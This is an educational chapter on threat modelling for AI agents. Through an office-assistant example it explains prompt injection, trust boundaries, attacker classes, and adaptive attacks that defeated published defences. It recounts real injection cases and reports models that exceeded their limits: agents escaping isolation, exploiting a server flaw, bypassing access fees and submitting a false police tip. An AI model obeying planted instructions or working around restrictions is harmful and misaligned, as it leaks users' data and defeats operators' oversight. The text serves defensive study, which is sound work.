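# Threat Models and Causal Threat Graphs for AI Agents

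## Agents, trust boundaries and the parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacks that a system should withstand. It states who might attack, what those attackers can control and know, what they could damage, and what the defender assumes. Engineers have long written threat models for networks, operating systems and web applications, and have more recently begun writing them for AI agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Agents pose a particular difficulty because text they read during ordinary work can change what they do next. A causal threat graph traces such an attack step by step, from something the attacker controls, such as the text of an email, to the resulting harm, and marks the points where a defence could stop it.

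### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, and an agent runs the model in a loop. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update state. The user supplies a goal, and a planner, which may be the model itself or a fixed program, breaks it into smaller tasks. The model then writes a request for a tool, such as a web search or a database query. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before it chooses again. The loop ends when the agent has met the goal, used up its budget, or refused to go on.

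Many agents also search a collection of documents. The software converts the query into a list of numbers called an embedding, finds the stored passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the context. An agent's memory holds the conversation so far, intermediate results and sometimes notes that persist after the session.

Because an agent's results feed back into its later decisions, a mistake at one step can affect later ones. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a standalone model end with the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, a manipulated decision can alter a file or stored note that the agent may read again several steps later.

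Suppose a mid-sized company has an AI office assistant that can read email, search company documents, keep notes, open a file of customer records, and send email inside and outside the company. Anyone outside the company can write to it, and a partner firm can upload documents to the index it searches. Each of these permissions has an innocent purpose. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to check the partner's new price list and write to a client about the renewal. To complete that one request, the assistant needs the partner's documents, the client's record and outgoing email.

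### One channel for instructions and data

The model reads everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are word fragments. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the body of a stranger's email. In the 2026 conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Christian Schneider describes this in hardware terms, saying that there is no privileged port for instructions.

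Older systems can separate instructions from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that it never runs the data stored there as a program. A database can accept a query template separately from the user's values, so that whatever the user types is treated only as a value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, finds no equivalent to these mechanisms in today's agents. Developers put markers around untrusted text and train models to respect them, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around this. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that prompt injection may never be eliminated as completely as the comparable attack on databases can be.

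A designer also can't simply forbid an agent to take instructions from outside, because a tool's documentation is outside text and the agent has to follow it to use the tool. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that has to summarize an issue in a software project, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarizes both. This is helpful, but it works by the same mechanism as an attack. They argue that the two differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

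Prompt injection attacks exploit this shared channel. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) gives definitions in mathematical notation. Let $x$ be the user's task and $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ the agent's observations while working on it.

- In **direct prompt injection** the attacker writes the task itself: $x = x_{\text{adv}}$.
- In **indirect prompt injection** the task is benign, $x = x_{\text{ben}}$, but the attacker controls some observation, $o_j = o_{j,\text{adv}}$, such as a web page, a document or an email.

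An indirect attack succeeds only when the agent treats the planted text as authoritative and produces an effect that nobody authorized. If the office assistant reads a malicious email and only tells the employee that it contains odd instructions, the attacker's text has reached the model but the attack has not yet succeeded.

A system much like the office assistant has already failed in this way. Schneider recounts that in June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that began with one email containing invisible text and worked without anyone opening it. When the user later asked for a summary of recent mail, the retrieval system pulled the email into the context, and its hidden instructions led Copilot to build an image link whose address contained sensitive email content. The user's browser sent out that content when it loaded the "image". Microsoft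 has since fixed the flaw. Schneider notes that email ingestion, retrieval, the model call and the tool connectors would each have passed a separate review.

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without it manages to misuse. The office assistant fits this description well because it can open the customer file and the outsider cannot.

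### Trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out two such points, where outside content enters the model's context and where the model's output reaches software that will act on it. Baek and colleagues sort boundaries by whether the other side is people, other agents, tools and services, or the wider environment. In the office assistant, incoming mail and the partner's documents cross a boundary on their way to the model. Another boundary lies between the model's request to send a message and the mail program that sends it. The boundary around the assistant's notes is easier to overlook because the notes seem to belong to the assistant. If a stranger's email can influence what the assistant writes down, a later session will read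 text that the stranger helped to compose.

A system can have a trust boundary and still fail to enforce it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but let `ping`, a network test, run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and run `ping` on a server name that contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker.

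The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work for the defences to hold. The classical definition, in NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, covers all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the sandbox that confines the tools, the policy itself and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. Every action has to pass through the monitor, and designers try to keep the whole base small because an error anywhere in it can defeat the rest. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on a component, whether or not the component has earned that trust.

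Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the trusted computing base (TCB) as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. They list the model's weights and standing instructions, the systems that run and confine tools, the systems that store and issue credentials, and the indexing pipeline and stores for a company's own documents.

### Protected weights, untrusted outputs

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place the weights inside the TCB, but they also call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation before anything executes them. This seems contradictory, because the security of the whole system depends on the components inside the TCB.

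The two statements answer different questions. One concerns who can change the weights, the other whether software should act on what the model writes.

Suppose the company stores the weights on a read-only disk and checks their cryptographic signature each time the office assistant starts. An outsider then sends an email with instructions to forward the customer file. The model may comply even though its weights are unchanged, because the signature check does not test how the model responds to input. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* assumes an adversary of this kind, who cannot modify the model's parameters or the software around it but tries to cause an unauthorized action through an input channel.

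Suppose instead that someone swaps the weights for a version with a hidden tendency to leak customer data. If a program outside the model refuses to send customer records to outside addresses, and nothing can bypass it, the records still stay in the company. But that program does not check whether contract summaries are accurate, and the company relies completely on the weights for that. So whether the weights belong in the trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the security property in question and on what else enforces it.

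This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB). Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as a central but probabilistic part of the TCB in many agent systems. They are uneasy about this because a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the remaining 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the same eleven real attacks but puts the model outside the TCB. The earlier paper mostly describes how people build agents now, with the model's good behaviour as a main line of defence, while the later one prescribes how they should build them. Under the later paper's approach, the security argument should hold even if the model has a backdoor in its parameters, and the enforcement software must withstand the model as an operating system withstands a hostile program. As a precedent, the paper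 cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) likewise places the tools and the agent's runtime inside the trust boundary and the model outside it. But some designs cannot keep every model outside. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, classifiers built on language models help decide which content reaches the agent and which actions may go ahead. Enforcement there depends partly on a model's outputs, so protecting its weights cannot be enough. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's pairing makes sense only where something other than a model makes the final decision.

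The document index is also on the list, and it raises the same issue because a partner firm can add documents to the office assistant's index. The company has to protect the indexing software from tampering and still distrust the documents that pass through it.

### What a threat model contains

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises writers of internet standards, defines a threat model as the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have. A threat model is used to identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope, since a sufficiently determined and well-resourced attacker can defeat nearly any system. The document's threat model for the internet assumes that the attacker controls almost all communication between computers, but that the computers at either end are not compromised.

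For agents, a usable threat model has four parts, and a short one for the office assistant might run as follows.

| Part | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Adversary | An outsider with no account at the company |
| Capabilities | Can send the assistant any number of emails with any text; cannot read its notes or its replies to employees |
| Assets and security properties | The customer file; no record leaves the company without an employee's authorization |
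| Assumptions | The mail program and operating system are sound; employees are honest; the outsider has no employee's password |

A threat model can describe each part in more detail. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five classes of adversary, from the unprivileged outsider to the insider, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The assumptions need as much care as the attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assume that a well-meaning developer without security expertise built the system, that it has some sandboxing, and that its content filters can fail. If the company drops the assumption about passwords, the outsider can type a task directly, and a defence that treats email as untrusted but accepts every task from a logged-in employee no longer helps.

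A list of attacks differs from a threat model because it doesn't show which attacks could work on a particular system. "Memory poisoning" may be on the list, but it threatens the office assistant only if text from an email can get into the notes and a later session acts on them. Schneider calls a catalogue of risks without a picture of the system a checklist with no map. Baek and colleagues provide a much richer taxonomy, which links each threat to the surface it affects, the boundary it crosses and the property it violates, but they deliberately leave out the order of events.

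A risk assessment goes further than a threat model. It has to identify threats, estimate their likelihood and determine their consequences (Surridge, Senior and Guthrie, 2025). The table above leaves out likelihood, so it would be the same whether outsiders tried this attack every day or once a decade. Surridge and colleagues also argue that the tools and knowledge bases behind such assessments lack causal models, even though a threat to one component can cause damage in another. An estimate of likelihood is hard to defend if nobody has worked out how the threat leads to the damage.

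### Degrees of formality

Most threat models are structured prose. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), on agents that fall into endless loops, has labelled paragraphs for assumptions, attacker capabilities and scope. The attacker can craft documents, requests and error conditions but cannot touch the source code. Safeguards such as retry limits may be missing. A careful reader can check a proposed attack against that description, but a program cannot do so reliably.

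A program can analyze a threat model written as a graph or a set of logical rules. *ATAG* (2025) includes an algorithm that takes an attack graph for an AI application and collects attack paths with their risk scores. Schneider argues that attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it, similarly let an analyst switch off a control and recompute the result. However, the program can use only what somebody entered, so if a connection is missing from the graph, any attack path that depends on it will be missing from the output.

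A mathematical model supports proofs. *PerMIT* (2026) offers machine-checked theorems about the integrity of an agent's persistent memory. Its attacker controls all tool outputs and anything the user pastes, but not what the user types. The theorems therefore rely on a channel that reliably distinguishes typing from pasting, which the paper includes in its trusted computing base (TCB). The distinction matters in an office because an employee who copies a paragraph from the partner's document into a request gives the assistant text from outside. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumption about how the model reasons, but it assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants. Its guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the policy permits.

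A threat model needs more than formal notation to reach this level. The earlier definitions of prompt injection are exact, but we can't use them to draw conclusions about a particular system until we also specify which actions its software can take and which checks those actions must pass.

### Where the phrase comes from

Dehghantanha and Homayoun appear to have been the first, in 2026, to use "causal threat graph" for AI agents, meaning a directed graph whose edges show how one compromised element leads to the next. The term is not standard, and the idea is considerably older. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a review of graphical security models, traces "vulnerability cause graphs" to 2006 work by Ardi, Byers and Shahmehri. These graphs connect a software flaw to the conditions that caused it. *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks*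 (Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues, 2020) derives causal models from attack trees to hold insiders accountable. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) found that 28 of 70 types of attack graph modelled causal dependencies.

Some related graphs have almost identical names, but "causal" does not always mean the same thing in them. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025) tracks how risk spreads over time through a train control system. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), a "causal relationship attack graph" links the steps of attacks staged to test security products, for instance when one step reads a file that an earlier step wrote. An edge in that graph represents something that happened, whereas an edge in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's graph may represent something that an analyst believes an attacker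 could bring about.

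## Who the attacker is and what the attacker can do

An attack path starts at something the attacker controls, so anyone drawing a causal threat graph has to decide first what the attacker controls. For the office assistant, "an outsider with no account at the company" was enough to get started. That description leaves open whether the outsider knows which model the company uses, how many emails they can send before somebody notices, and whether they learn anything from the ones that fail, any of which can decide whether an attack works.

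### Five classes of adversary

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort attackers by where they stand in relation to the agent:

- An **external attacker** has no special access and deals with the agent as any member of the public could, for instance by typing a prompt meant to override its rules or by sending it a link to a malicious page.
- A **malicious content provider** controls something the agent may read, such as a web page with hidden text, a PDF or the response of an outside service. This attacker may never use the agent. An unsuspecting user brings the content in.
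- A **supply-chain attacker** tampers with a component that the agent depends on. One example is a calculator plugin that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges.
- An **insider** can change the configuration, the standing instructions, the stored credentials or the document collection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mostly have mistakes in mind here, but they note that an insider could also switch off logging to prepare a later attack.
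- A **compromised service** is a legitimate system that the agent relies on and an attacker has taken over. Someone who breaks into the mail account an agent uses can send it instructions through a channel that looks genuine.

The outsider in the office assistant example fits two of these descriptions. They are an external attacker because they write to a public address, and a content provider because their text takes effect while the assistant is working for somebody else. The second label is more useful for drawing a graph because it shows that the path depends on an employee's harmless request to bring the email to the model.

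The partner firm is a content provider if its own staff write a malicious document. If a thief uses the firm's login to upload the same document, the firm is a compromised service. The assistant would read the same text in both cases. The difference matters for prevention because a contract may deter the firm but won't deter the thief.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also state which defences these attackers face, because a system without defences would be trivial to break. Besides the sandbox and the fallible content filters, they assume the agent has no administrator rights on production servers. They don't assume the model resists manipulation. Operators should expect it to follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

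For the office assistant, these assumptions help the company less than they seem to. A sandbox confines the code an agent runs, but the outsider only needs the assistant to send an email, which is one of its ordinary jobs.

### Position, knowledge, goal and persistence

The five classes describe little besides the attacker's position. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* classifies each attack by position and also by the attacker's knowledge, goal and persistence. Its positions are external, for attackers who can only plant content; semi-trusted, for those with legitimate but limited access; and supply-chain. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker also knows the architecture, and a white-box attacker knows the model's weights as well. The goal is to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three classical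 categories, which are coarser than the seven goals that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list. Persistence is either one-shot or a campaign over many sessions.

| Axis | The outsider | The partner firm |
|---|---|---|
| Position | External | Semi-trusted, because the company lets it upload documents |
| Knowledge | Black-box at most | Black-box, or gray-box if it has learned how the company set up the assistant |
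| Goal | Confidentiality: obtain the customer file | Perhaps integrity: make its own prices look better in summaries |
| Persistence | One-shot or persistent | Persistent, because a document stays in the index |

Separate axes can describe attackers who are weak in one respect and strong in another. For example, the survey classifies an attacker using GCG as external and white-box. GCG is an automated method that uses a model's gradients to find a string of text that defeats its safety training. An attacker with no access to a company's systems can still examine the internals of the model those systems use if its developer has published the weights.

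The outsider is harder to place than the table suggests, because even a black-box attacker sees the system's outputs, and the outsider can't read what the assistant tells employees. The persistence axis covers both an attacker who keeps trying and a planted text that keeps having an effect, which are different things. The partner firm could upload one document, never return, and still affect every later search that retrieves it. Insiders have no obvious position either, although the same survey separately lists the developer and the operator among six kinds of actor that can prove untrustworthy.

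### What a capability consists of

A graph needs finer detail than a label on an axis. Let $V$ be the set of nodes in the graph, such as the inbox, the document index, the model's context and the outgoing mail. An attacker's capability can then be written as

$$c = (W, R, K, n, A)$$

where $W \subseteq V$ contains the nodes the attacker can write to and $R \subseteq V$ those they can read. $K$ is what they know about the system at the start, including its defences, and $n$ is the number of attempts they can make. $A$ records whether they can adapt, meaning that they can revise the attack after studying a defence or watching it block them.

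Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, express adaptation as a formula. The attacker's $k$-th attempt is

$$q_k = M(x_i, \mathcal{D}_{k-1})$$

where $M$ is the attacker's method, $x_i$ is what they can see of the task, and $\mathcal{D}_{k-1}$ is the feedback from earlier attempts. A static attacker ignores $\mathcal{D}_{k-1}$ and would send the same text whatever had happened before.

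The outsider can send email to the inbox but can read only their own mailbox. They have unlimited attempts and can adapt, but they get almost no feedback beyond whether a customer record arrives. If none does, they can't tell whether a filter caught the email, the model ignored it, or no employee has asked for a summary yet.

Write access can also cover only part of a node. In the indirect attacks that Mao and colleagues study, the attacker can change a designated part of a web page, file or tool response, while the user's task stays the same. The outsider chooses the words of an email but may be unable to alter the mail server's record of where it came from. A defence that checks the sender relies on the attacker being unable to alter that record.

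Capabilities can be compared entry by entry. Attacker $c'$ is at least as strong as attacker $c$ if

$$W \subseteq W', \quad R \subseteq R', \quad K \subseteq K', \quad n \le n'$$

and $c'$ can adapt whenever $c$ can. The stronger attacker can always ignore the extra advantages and do what the weaker one would have done. So a defence that stops every attack by $c'$ also stops every attack by $c$. But some pairs have no stronger member. The outsider can write to the inbox and the partner firm to the index, so the company has to check both.

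A class name leaves most of these entries unspecified. "Malicious content provider" covers both a person who leaves one comment on a web page and never comes back and the owner of the page, who can watch the server logs for the agent's visits and serve it a different version each time. Both write to the same node, but the owner gets more attempts and some feedback. The meaning of "gray-box" also varies. In the layered survey it means knowing the architecture, whereas other researchers use it for an attacker who has seen the standing instructions or the list of tools.

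### What published attacks assume

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports how much access to the model researchers assume an attacker has. Of 77 papers on threats to agents that specify this access, 51.9% assume the attacker can only send queries and see the results, and 27.3% require no access to the model. Another 15.6% assume a white-box attacker, and 5.2% assume a gray-box attacker.

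Few papers require much else of the attacker. About a fifth require access to training or gradients, 5.8% require the ability to execute tools, 3.5% require a channel between agents, and 2.3% require direct write access to the agent's memory. Even the attacks on memory mostly reach it through ordinary queries.

In the ToolHijacker attack, an attacker without access to the target agent publishes a malicious description of a tool and waits for the agent to find and select the tool. This worked in up to 96.7% of attempts against GPT-4o on one benchmark. Attackers who lack the target's weights can also use the weights of other models to develop an attack. The prompts in Imprompter were optimized on models with public weights and then worked on commercial agents whose weights the attackers had never seen.

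Shahriar and colleagues note that black-box attacks are also the easiest to study, since they require no training pipeline or special equipment. The percentages therefore reflect what researchers choose to study as much as what real attackers do. They still show that an attacker often doesn't need privileged access.

The papers are less informative about an attacker who is an outsider. Of the 74 papers with an identifiable entry point, 56.8% attack through the user's query or the standing instructions. Tool responses appear in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20 and retrieved documents in 17. Much of the evidence is therefore about people who type to an agent and read its reply, which an outsider can't do.

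### Attackers who adapt

Many defences appear to work well until someone makes a serious attempt to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests that replayed a fixed list of known attacks or ran a generic automated attack not tailored to the defence.

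The new study gave the attacker more room. It allowed for three levels of access: full access to the model's internals, access to its output probabilities, and access to its final text only. It placed no tight limit on computing power. For each defence the researchers chose whichever method seemed most promising:

- gradient-based optimization;
- reinforcement learning, in which one language model learns to write attacks against another;
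- a genetic search, which keeps the best attempts and has a language model vary them;
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Static attacks had succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this injection, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injections, the success rate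 rose from 2% to 96%.

Tests of a defence called MELON show the effect of changing only the attacker's knowledge, $K$. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call can't have come from the user, so MELON flags an injection. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this scheme. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON, the search soon found text that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions whenever it was only summarizing. The second run then didn't repeat the malicious call, and the success rate rose to 95%.

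These attackers had some advantages that the office assistant's outsider lacks. Against the detectors, for example, the automated search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending email would not see. These advantages matter less than one might hope, because human participants also beat every defence in the study, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans succeeded every time, though a case counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. An individual attacker would do worse, but a company with a public email address faces more than one attacker.

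Mao and colleagues studied a different kind of adaptation, in which the attacker practises beforehand and then gets a single try. Their attacker is an AI agent. It commits to a hypothesis about why a certain attack should work, writes the attack, runs it against the target in a sandbox, and checks whether the target's behaviour fits the explanation. The agent keeps an explanation for later use only if it has been confirmed at least three times, at least once by a successful attack, and its overall record is good enough.

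The tests covered two production agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models on three sets of tasks, for 18 settings in total. On new tasks, with one attempt each and no feedback, the method succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. That gap slightly overstates the method's advantage, because replaying the benchmarks' own published attacks unchanged succeeded about 37% of the time on average, better than any of the rivals. On one of the three sets of tasks, replaying those attacks also slightly beat the new method.

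Success rates also varied widely around the average. Attacks succeeded about 75% of the time when the attacker was the user and could send several messages. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the attacker can only plant text in what the agent reads, the rate was 25% with Claude Code and 20% with Codex. AgentDyn is the closer match for the office assistant. Even these lower rates are poor for the defender when each try takes the attacker one email.

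The number of attempts $n$ needs care because this attacker practises on their own copy of a similar agent. The company can't restrict that practice by limiting how many messages it accepts from one sender.

Defenders can also use this research, because each stored explanation includes the condition that makes the attack possible. Repairing those conditions cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points. By Nasr and colleagues' proposed standard, a repair must keep working after the attacker has studied it.

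### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against the strongest possible attacker. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. They would put little trust in a defence that a cluster of GPUs could break in a day. A good result against weaker attackers may show only that those attackers lacked knowledge or money.

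If one attacker can do everything another can, a defence that withstands the stronger attacker needs no separate test against the weaker one. Testing only against the weaker attacker doesn't show whether the defence would withstand the stronger one. Skilled attackers also matter in practice because once one of them discovers a method, much less skilled people can copy it.

A threat model can give the attacker so much power that every design fails. An attacker who can write to every node, including the program that checks outgoing mail, always wins. A company couldn't use that threat model to choose between two designs, because neither would pass.

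Published threat models limit what the attacker can write but place few limits on the attacker's other abilities. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) assumes that adversaries can plant content, manipulate the output of tools and try to forge credentials. They cannot forge a cryptographic signature without the key, alter sealed records without leaving a trace, or reach the component that decides whether each action may go ahead. The threat model excludes attacks that only exhaust the system's resources.

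Some designs can withstand attacks under limits of this kind. Tallam cites CaMeL, a system that works out its sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't change that sequence. CaMeL provably rules out a class of prompt injections, regardless of their wording. It completed 77% of tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 84% without the protection.

For the office assistant, it is reasonable to assume that the outsider can write any text, send unlimited emails and know exactly how the assistant works, but has no write access to the mail program, the index or an employee's account. Text is easy to produce, and details of a design tend to leak. Taking over the mail program would require a separate break-in, which belongs in the graph as its own path. These limits on the attacker hold only if something other than a language model makes the final decision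 about outgoing mail.

Assuming only the strongest attacker can also lead a company to discard useful defences. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still recommend detectors as one layer among several because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. So the company may want to include a second, weaker attacker in its threat model. It would use the strong attacker to judge whether the customer file is safe, and the weaker one to help decide whether a detector that works like a spam filter is worth its false alarms.

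### Cases that strain the classes

Suppose the partner firm's documents contain a legitimate instruction to send renewal details to the address in its latest email. The outsider then sends an email that appears to come from the partner and gives a new address. Together, the two texts may lead the assistant to send a client's record to the outsider, even though neither contains an order to steal anything. An analyst who examined each source separately could miss the attack path.

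Mao and colleagues describe a comparable case with a single attacker, who asked a coding agent for six routine edits that together removed a security check. When two attackers divide the work, the analyst can treat them as one attacker with

$$W = W_1 \cup W_2, \quad R = R_1 \cup R_2, \quad K = K_1 \cup K_2$$

and look for paths again. Five classes allow 26 combinations of two or more, but the company needn't check them all. A design that withstands the largest combination it considers plausible also withstands the smaller ones inside it. The difficulty is deciding where to stop, since adding an insider who can authorize the release of customer records defeats almost anything. In the renewal example the partner was innocent, so the analyst has to include text that nobody wrote with bad intentions.

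An attack can also come through a compromised peer agent, such as a scheduling agent that reads outside email and passes tasks to the company's office assistant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list has no class for compromised peer agents, although "compromised service" comes close. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists peer agents as a separate kind of actor, and Tallam includes agents that are compromised, misconfigured or acting under a manipulated delegation.

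If the outsider took over the scheduling agent with an email, the outsider is still the attacker and the scheduling agent is another node on the path. Treating the agent as a separate attacker would hide the first step, which might be the easiest to block. If another company runs the scheduling agent, the office assistant's owner can't see how it might be compromised, so it makes sense to start the path at the scheduling agent and assume it can send any message.

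Tallam's design limits the damage in either case. An agent acting on a chain of requests gets only the permissions that every member of the chain holds. If the scheduling agent can't open the customer file, the office assistant can't open it on the scheduling agent's behalf.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than those in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where Claude models gained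 unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server with an injection flaw, which it used to run commands and finish its calculations. In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

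A threat model that begins with an adversary cannot represent these events. A graph can, if some paths start from an ordinary occurrence, such as an error message or a page that fails to load. The later steps may be the same as in an attack. A rule that stops an agent from submitting forms without approval would block the false tip whether it came from the model's own mistake or from a planted instruction.

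Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in these cases as persistence, in which the model meets a restriction and works around it. This resembles the adaptive attacker's entry $A$, without the malice, so it would be wrong to model these cases as random faults like a failed disk. Some researchers go further and argue that a threat model should count the agent itself as a possible adversary.

Another option is to define the violation without mentioning an attacker. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile of what an agent is for, covering its permitted tasks, tools and data. The paper defines "intent drift" as any action in a run that breaks the profile, whatever caused it. It also divides requests into benign, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious. An out-of-scope request comes from someone who means no harm but asks for something outside the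 agent's job.

Such requests are hard to recognize without a profile. On a benchmark of 887 examples, a classifier given only the agent's raw configuration scored 8% at identifying them, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With the profile, it scored 76%. But a profile only helps identify requests that its writers anticipated, and whoever wrote the instructions for Haiku 4.5 didn't anticipate forms.

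## Assets and security properties at risk

The outsider in the running example wants the customer file, but the office assistant offers an attacker other targets too. It holds a token for sending company mail, every answer it writes costs the company money, and employees act on its summaries without checking them. A threat model has to list what is worth protecting and which conditions must remain true.

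### Assets and attacker goals

Dehghantanha and Homayoun name four kinds of asset: sensitive data, credentials, infrastructure and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. Security engineers traditionally use three properties to describe harm to an asset. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read it, integrity means only authorized people can change it, and availability means it works when someone needs it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also consider accountability, which means investigators can later rely on the records of who did what.

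| Asset | In the office assistant | Main properties at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Customer file, employees' mail | Confidentiality; integrity if someone alters a record |
| Credentials | Token for sending company mail | Confidentiality; accountability, because a thief's mail would look like the assistant's |
| Infrastructure | Servers and the paid model service | Availability; integrity if malicious code runs |
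| Correct behaviour | Accurate summaries, no email that nobody asked for | Integrity |

Their taxonomy gives attackers seven goals:

- G1, data exfiltration: obtaining private data, including the agent's hidden instructions.
- G2, integrity subversion: making the agent give wrong answers or break its rules.
- G3, privilege escalation: using the agent's permissions to do what the attacker can't do directly.
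- G4, resource abuse: wasting computing power or running up bills.
- G5, fraud: making unauthorized payments or producing scam messages.
- G6, persistence: leaving something behind, such as a poisoned note, that keeps working in later sessions.
- G7, supply-chain compromise: tampering with model weights, plugins or datasets before the agent uses them.

G3, G6 and G7 are enablers, which extend the attacker's reach and usually come before the harm. G1, G4 and G5 are outcomes, in which the victim loses something. G2 can be an outcome, as when an email makes the assistant misquote a price, or an enabler, as when an email makes it ignore a rule about outside recipients, which makes a later leak possible.

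The distinction affects how a company counts its risks. A poisoned note causes no loss on the day the attacker plants it, so an analyst who looks only for losses would miss it. But treating the note and the later leak as separate losses would count one attack twice.

### Why the classical properties are too coarse

Suppose the company also lets the office assistant tidy shared folders, and it deletes forty contract drafts. The assistant did its job if an employee asked for a cleanup, but the deletion is sabotage if the request came from a stranger by email. Integrity means that data is changed only with authorization. The assistant's account has permission to delete files in both cases, and the file server logs the same account deleting the same drafts, so neither the permissions nor the log shows whether the deletion violated integrity.

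Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that standard tests of agent security share this problem. One author went through all 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and wrote a plausible innocent scenario for each. For example, forwarding a Facebook security code to an outside address could be a way to share a login with a trusted partner. Some of these scenarios are probably rare, so a warning based on the action alone may still be useful, but banning the action would block legitimate work.

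The wording of a request isn't enough to determine whether an agent should act on it either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, the first email claims that company policy has already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, while the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the assistant should reply depends on what the user asked it to do, and a detector that reads only the email doesn't have that information.

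### Four properties and five oracles

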